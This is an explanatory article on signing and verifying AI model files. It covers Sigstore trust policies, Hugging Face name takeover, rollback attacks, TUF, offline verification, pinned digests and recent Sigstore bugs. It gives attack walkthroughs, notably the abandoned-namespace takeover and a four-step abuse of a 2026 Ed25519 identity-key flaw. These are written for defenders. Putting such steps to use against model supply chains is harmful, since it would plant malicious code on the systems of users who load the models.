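Users also have to decide which identities to trust. As Sigstore's *Threat Model* explains, a valid keyless signature shows that the signer logged in with a certain identity at a certain time. It doesn't show that this person should have been able to log in, or should have signed that model. Sigstore therefore recommends a policy that covers which identities may sign which software, which login services to accept and how to handle revocation.

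A company that runs five models can write a verification policy in an afternoon, but a loading library would need one that covers millions of model names.

### When a name changes hands

Model names can also change owners. In *Model Namespace Reuse*, Saraf and Balassiano (2025) showed that anyone could register an author name on Hugging Face after its owner deleted the account. The new owner could then upload a different model under the old model's full name.

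The two researchers, from the security company Palo Alto Networks, tried this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. Both services offered models from Hugging Face accounts that no longer existed. For each service, the researchers registered an abandoned account name and uploaded a model with hidden code. When they deployed the models, the code gave them access to the environments where the models ran. After they reported the problem in February 2025, Google began scanning daily for models whose accounts no longer exist, and it now blocks their deployment.

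When a model moves to a new owner, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so existing programs keep working. If the old owner then deletes their account, a stranger can register the old name and replace the redirect with a malicious model without users seeing any interruption.

A signature check would stop this attack if the user's software had a record of the original signer, but not if the software looked up the expected signer on the model's current page, which the stranger controls.

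### Who could keep track of the signers?

Publishers can announce their own signing identities, and Sigstore recommends doing so on a page that is easy to find and only trusted people can edit. For example, the Python Software Foundation publishes a table of signed Python releases with each release manager's email address and login service. Sigstore also suggests mentioning the signature in the project's README, with a link to the details. On Hugging Face, the README is in the same repository as the model, so an attacker who took over the repository could change the link.

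Verifying by default is easier for a vendor catalog. Software that loads NVIDIA's models, for example, needs only one rule, which is to accept NVIDIA's root certificate for NVIDIA's releases.

A hub could keep a list of permitted signers for each model name, and loading libraries could download it. This would cover the most models with the least work for users. But an intruder who controlled the hub could change the list, unless the hub signed it with keys it kept offline.

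The user's software could also record who signed each model. PyPI's *Security model and considerations* describes a user who trusts the first identity seen for a package name. If a later release comes from another identity, or has no attestation, the user can detect the change automatically. The same method would work for models and needs no central list.

### What should software do with unsigned models?

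Suppose one model in 1,000 is signed. If a loading library refuses unsigned models, users lose access to the other 999, and most will turn the check off. If the library accepts unsigned models, an attacker who can alter the signed one can also delete its signature, and the library will load the altered model as it would any other unsigned model.

Checking signatures only when they are present would therefore catch accidental damage and careless attackers, but not a competent one. The table shows how the alternatives would work in this example:

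| Rule | Unsigned models refused | Would it catch an attacker who deletes the signature? |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse every unsigned model | 999 | Yes |
| Check a signature only if there is one | 0 | No |
| Require signatures from named publishers | 0, if only the signing publisher is on the list | Yes, for that publisher |
| Remember who has signed before | 0 | Yes, after the first successful check |
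| Warn about every unsigned model | 0 | Only if the user acts on the warning |

Requiring signatures only from a list of named publishers is the best option for most companies. A company could require a valid IBM signature on any model it requests under IBM's name and still load unsigned models from other publishers. An IBM Granite model whose signature had been deleted would then fail verification. The rule has to depend on the name the user requested, not on the files that arrive. It wouldn't protect someone who mistyped the name and got an impostor's model, or who chose a third party's quantized copy.

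Verification by default needs exceptions for publishers with older, unsigned releases. NVIDIA, for example, has left some versions of DashCamNet from 2021 and 2022 unsigned. A rule that exempted everything dated before April 2025 would be risky, because an attacker who controlled the catalog could give a new file an old date. Listing the digests of the old versions that the company still uses would be safer.

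If a loading library shipped such a list to everyone, its maintainers would have to decide who belongs on it and update it quickly when a publisher changed its signer. An outdated entry would block an authentic model for every user.

Software that records a model's signer on the first download needs no such list, but it can't detect an attack on that download and would record the attacker's identity as the right one. It also needs somewhere to keep its records. A model server on Kubernetes often starts with an empty disk, so every start would count as a first download unless the cluster stored the records centrally.

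Legitimate changes in how a publisher signs its models would also cause false alarms. IBM switched from keyless signing to a certificate with Granite 5.0. Software that stored one signer per publisher would report the switch as a possible attack. Storing one signer per model would avoid the false alarm, but the software would have no signer on record for a newly released model.

At this signing rate, a warning about every unsigned model would be nearly useless. Someone who loaded all 1,000 models would see at least 999 warnings, and if an attacker had stripped the one real signature, the warning for that model would look like all the others. A warning that appears only when a publisher's signature goes missing would be rare enough for people to take seriously.

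A temporary warning period, as in Kliukovkin's proposal for KServe, can work inside a company because the company can sign its own models and approve outside ones before enforcement begins. It wouldn't work for a whole hub unless the signing rate rose first. Otherwise, the library would refuse the same 999 models when the warnings ended.

CoSAI expects that suppliers will sign in different ways and that some will provide fewer details than others. It recommends fallbacks that preserve as much verification as possible. These fallbacks are safe only if an organization chooses them in advance for each supplier. If the software falls back automatically whenever evidence is missing, an attacker can trigger the fallback by removing the evidence.

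### Old versions with valid signatures

An attacker who can't forge a signature may still be able to reuse one in a rollback attack. Suppose a publisher signs version 1 of a model, discovers a serious flaw and signs a corrected version 2. An intruder on the hub can answer requests for the newest version with version 1 and its original signature, which is still valid, so the check passes.

Signed Git commits have a similar weakness. Nesbitt cites a 2016 paper showing that a hostile server could rearrange a repository's branch pointers and deliver vulnerable code even if every commit had a valid signature. Signed commits on Hugging Face therefore wouldn't prove that a user had received the newest version.

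The documentation for version 1.1.1 of the OMS tool does not mention an expiry date or a release number in the signed manifest that a verifier could compare. Kliukovkin's proposal to also check the version does not specify how to make sure the version is current.

The Update Framework (TUF), a design for distributing software securely, already has a solution. Nesbitt explains how it divides the work among four kinds of signing key:

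- The root keys, which stay offline, determine which other keys are valid.
- The targets key signs the list of files and their digests.
- The snapshot key signs a statement of which version of that list is current.
- The timestamp key signs a short-lived confirmation that the snapshot is still the newest.

Only the timestamp key has to be on a server connected to the internet. An intruder who steals it can confirm existing information but can't add a file or change a digest.

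Version numbers prevent rollbacks, because software that has already seen snapshot 42 rejects snapshot 41. An intruder could instead keep serving snapshot 42 after the publisher has released 43, but the confirmation that 42 is the latest soon expires, and the software then detects that no new confirmation has arrived.

Users would hardly notice, since all of this happens during an ordinary download. The hub would do most of the work, running the system and protecting the offline keys. Sigstore uses TUF to distribute its own keys, but this doesn't protect the models that people sign with Sigstore.

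Model users also have good reasons to load old versions, such as repeating an experiment. A loader should therefore accept an old version if the user asked for it by number and refuse it if the user asked for the newest. To tell which version it has received, the loader needs a version number that the publisher has signed.

### Names that point to changing files

A user who pins a digest for a Hugging Face branch such as "main" will get an error as soon as the publisher updates the model, even if only the README changes.

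Checking only the signer allows legitimate updates but also rollbacks. A reasonable compromise is to look up the current commit when someone approves the model, verify its signature, and record the commit and digest. Servers would then load only that version until someone approved another.

Reusing an earlier verification result can also be unsafe, because a model's address may later point to different files. To avoid rereading a large model at every start, software might record that the model has already passed. Kliukovkin argues that the software should store that result under the files' digest, never under the model's address. Otherwise an attacker could wait for the authentic model to pass and then change what the address points to.

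### Sites without internet access

Some users with the strongest security needs run models on isolated networks. Kliukovkin writes that keyless verification requires access to Sigstore's public services, and therefore recommends ordinary keys or certificates for these networks.

Lack of internet access does not always prevent verification. According to Sigstore's *Cosign v3 is now available*, Sigstore's software can verify content offline. The signature file can carry the certificate and proof that the transparency log recorded the signing event. An isolated site then needs only a trusted copy of Sigstore's public keys, which an administrator can bring in with the model.

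A site can also run its own Sigstore installation. Red Hat's version of the signing tool can fetch that installation's settings through TUF, according to the *rh model signing* page on PyPI.

An offline site won't automatically learn that Sigstore has replaced or revoked a key, and short-lived confirmations of the newest version will expire while the site is offline. An administrator has to import updates regularly or accept that some information will be out of date. Pinning the approved version avoids much of this problem.

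### Are encrypted downloads and pinned digests enough?

Nesbitt reports hearing four or five times in a month that a signature seems to add only work, because the connection to the registry is already encrypted, the registry publishes a digest for each file, and the user's lockfile pins that digest.

The argument is stronger for models than for most software. Pinning works for all 1,000 models in the earlier example, not just the signed one. It requires nothing from the publisher, and users don't need to know who signed the model or keep up with changes to signing services. It works offline and blocks rollbacks, because an older version has a different digest. A company that tests one model thoroughly and runs it unchanged for two years gets most of the protection it needs from a pin.

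Nesbitt accepts that a signature ordinarily adds little. But a pin records whatever files the user received first. If an intruder had already replaced the weights, the user would pin the intruder's version, and every later check would pass. The same problem recurs with each new release, because the user has to get a new digest from somewhere.

A digest from an independent source, such as the publisher's own website, would solve this. But users would then have to find and copy a new value for every release, whereas with a signature they can check every release against the same identity or certificate.

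The table assumes that the user knows the right signer and refuses unsigned models from that publisher:

| Attack | Encrypted download alone | Pinned digest | Publisher's signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone alters the model on the network | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| An intruder alters it on the hub after the user pinned it | Not stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| An intruder alters it before the user's first download | Not stopped | Not stopped, unless the digest came from elsewhere | Stopped |
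| An intruder substitutes an older signed version | Not stopped | Stopped | Not stopped, unless the check covers the version |
| A stranger takes over an abandoned model name | Not stopped | Stopped for users who had already pinned the original | Stopped |
| A thief signs a false update with the publisher's identity | Not stopped | Stopped until the user pins the update | Not stopped |
| An insider alters a new model before the publisher signs it | Not stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped |

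The attack on xz, a widely used compression program, belongs in the last row. A maintainer added a backdoor while preparing a release archive by hand, and the backdoor was never in the project's Git repository. Neither a pin nor that maintainer's signature would have revealed it.

Nesbitt explains that in-toto could have caught the mismatch. It uses signed records of the files that go into and come out of each step of a release process. A check that the packaging step used exactly the files in the repository would have failed, because the archive contained extra ones. A model publisher could link training to packaging in the same way to detect whether someone replaced the weights between the two steps.

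The safest ordinary practice is to verify the publisher's signature when approving a model, then pin the digest of the approved model. Red Hat's package of the signing tool makes pinning easy because its `digest` command prints one digest for the whole model folder.

### The Sigstore flaw of November 2026

If loading libraries verified signatures by default, a bug in the signing system could affect a very large number of users at once. Chainguard's AI-based testing system found a bug that let anyone with a stolen login token keep signing indefinitely, and the company reported it on November 22, 2026.

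The bug defeated the ten-minute limit on certificates through a combination of a special public key and the way Sigstore handled timestamps.

Sigstore supports a signature method called Ed25519. A signature has two parts, R and S, and the verifier checks that

S·B = R + k·A

Here B is a fixed point on a mathematical curve, A is the signer's public key, and k is a hash of R, A and the message. A different message gives a different k, so a signature for one file normally fails on another.

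Sigstore accepted the curve's identity point as a public key, A. This point behaves like zero, so k·A is zero for any k. The verification equation, S·B = R + k·A, then becomes S·B = R, which doesn't depend on the message. As a result, one 64-byte signature is valid for every file.

The attack would have worked roughly like this:

1. The attacker steals a publisher's login token and uses it to get a certificate for the special key.
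2. Before the certificate expires, the attacker obtains a timestamp for the fixed signature.
3. Months later, the attacker attaches the same certificate, signature and timestamp to a new file.
4. The verifier sees a valid signature with a timestamp from the right ten minutes and accepts the file.

The timestamp was authentic, but the signature it covered was valid for any file. Chainguard notes that neither the unusual key nor the timestamp design was a problem on its own, which made the bug hard to find by testing one program at a time.

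The same-day fixes cover Sigstore's Go, Rust and Python software, but users still have to install them. Version 1.1.1 of the OMS tool accepts version 4.0 or later of Sigstore's Python library, including versions from before the fix, so an existing installation could remain vulnerable until someone updates the library.

To forge a signature on one of IBM's keyless Granite releases, an attacker would have needed a token for IBM's signing identity. NVIDIA's model signatures don't depend on Sigstore's certificates.

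### Other bugs in signing software

Signing without the keyless method is still exposed to bugs. Debian's *CVE-2026-54787* describes a flaw in how Sigstore's Go library handled ordinary long-lived keys. Versions before 1.2.1 didn't compare the time of signing with the key's expiry date, so someone with an expired key could still produce signatures that passed verification. Debian's tracker lists the older version in its "trixie" release as vulnerable, although newer releases have the fix.

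According to Debian's *CVE-2026-22703*, another flaw let cosign accept a transparency log entry unrelated to the file it was checking. An attacker with a stolen identity or key could attach such an entry to a forged file, so a publisher watching the log might never see a record of the forgery. Cosign versions 2.6.2 and 3.0.4 fixed the flaw.

A third bug affected only version 2.0.0 of Sigstore's Java library. An attacker who had stolen the temporary key from a signer's computer could reuse it later with an old certificate. According to NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, the test meant to catch this was built incorrectly.

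All four bugs required the attacker to steal a token or key first. Without signature checks, an attacker who can write to the storage needs neither, so the bugs are a poor argument for leaving models unsigned. They do give users reason to keep verification software up to date and to pin approved digests, since none of the bugs would let an altered file match a pinned digest.

A break-in at Sigstore's certificate service would be worse than any of these bugs, because the intruder could obtain certificates in anyone's name. Sigstore's threat model relies on public logs to reveal the false certificates and on offline root keys to revoke trust in the service. This works only if publishers watch the logs and users get the updated keys.

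### Do official rules require signed models?

The US government guidance that comes closest to recommending signed models is still a draft. In January 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) published an outline of security controls for predictive AI, such as systems that screen job applicants or forecast equipment failures. The proposed controls include software integrity, provenance and component authenticity.

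Verifying a model's signature would be a natural way to meet all three controls, but the list gives only their names and doesn't specify a method. Organizations would apply the controls as needed. NIST plans a separate volume for generative AI, which includes language models.

NIST had intended to publish a fuller draft for comment by the third quarter of fiscal year 2026, a quarter that ended in June. On October 20, the renamed project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, still listed the January outline as the latest draft. NIST aims to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources.

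CoSAI is firmer, saying that model users "must" verify signed claims about a model, but this is industry advice with no legal force. EU and UK rules and guidance on AI security may be stricter than the American drafts.

Defense contracts could make some of the advice mandatory. The Pentagon is to write a new security requirement for AI, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*. The firm expects the requirement's drafters to consider NIST's AI guidance, because the Pentagon has often made NIST's cybersecurity standards mandatory. If the requirement covered component authenticity, suppliers would have to show how they had checked their models, and a publisher's signature would be one of the easier ways to do that.
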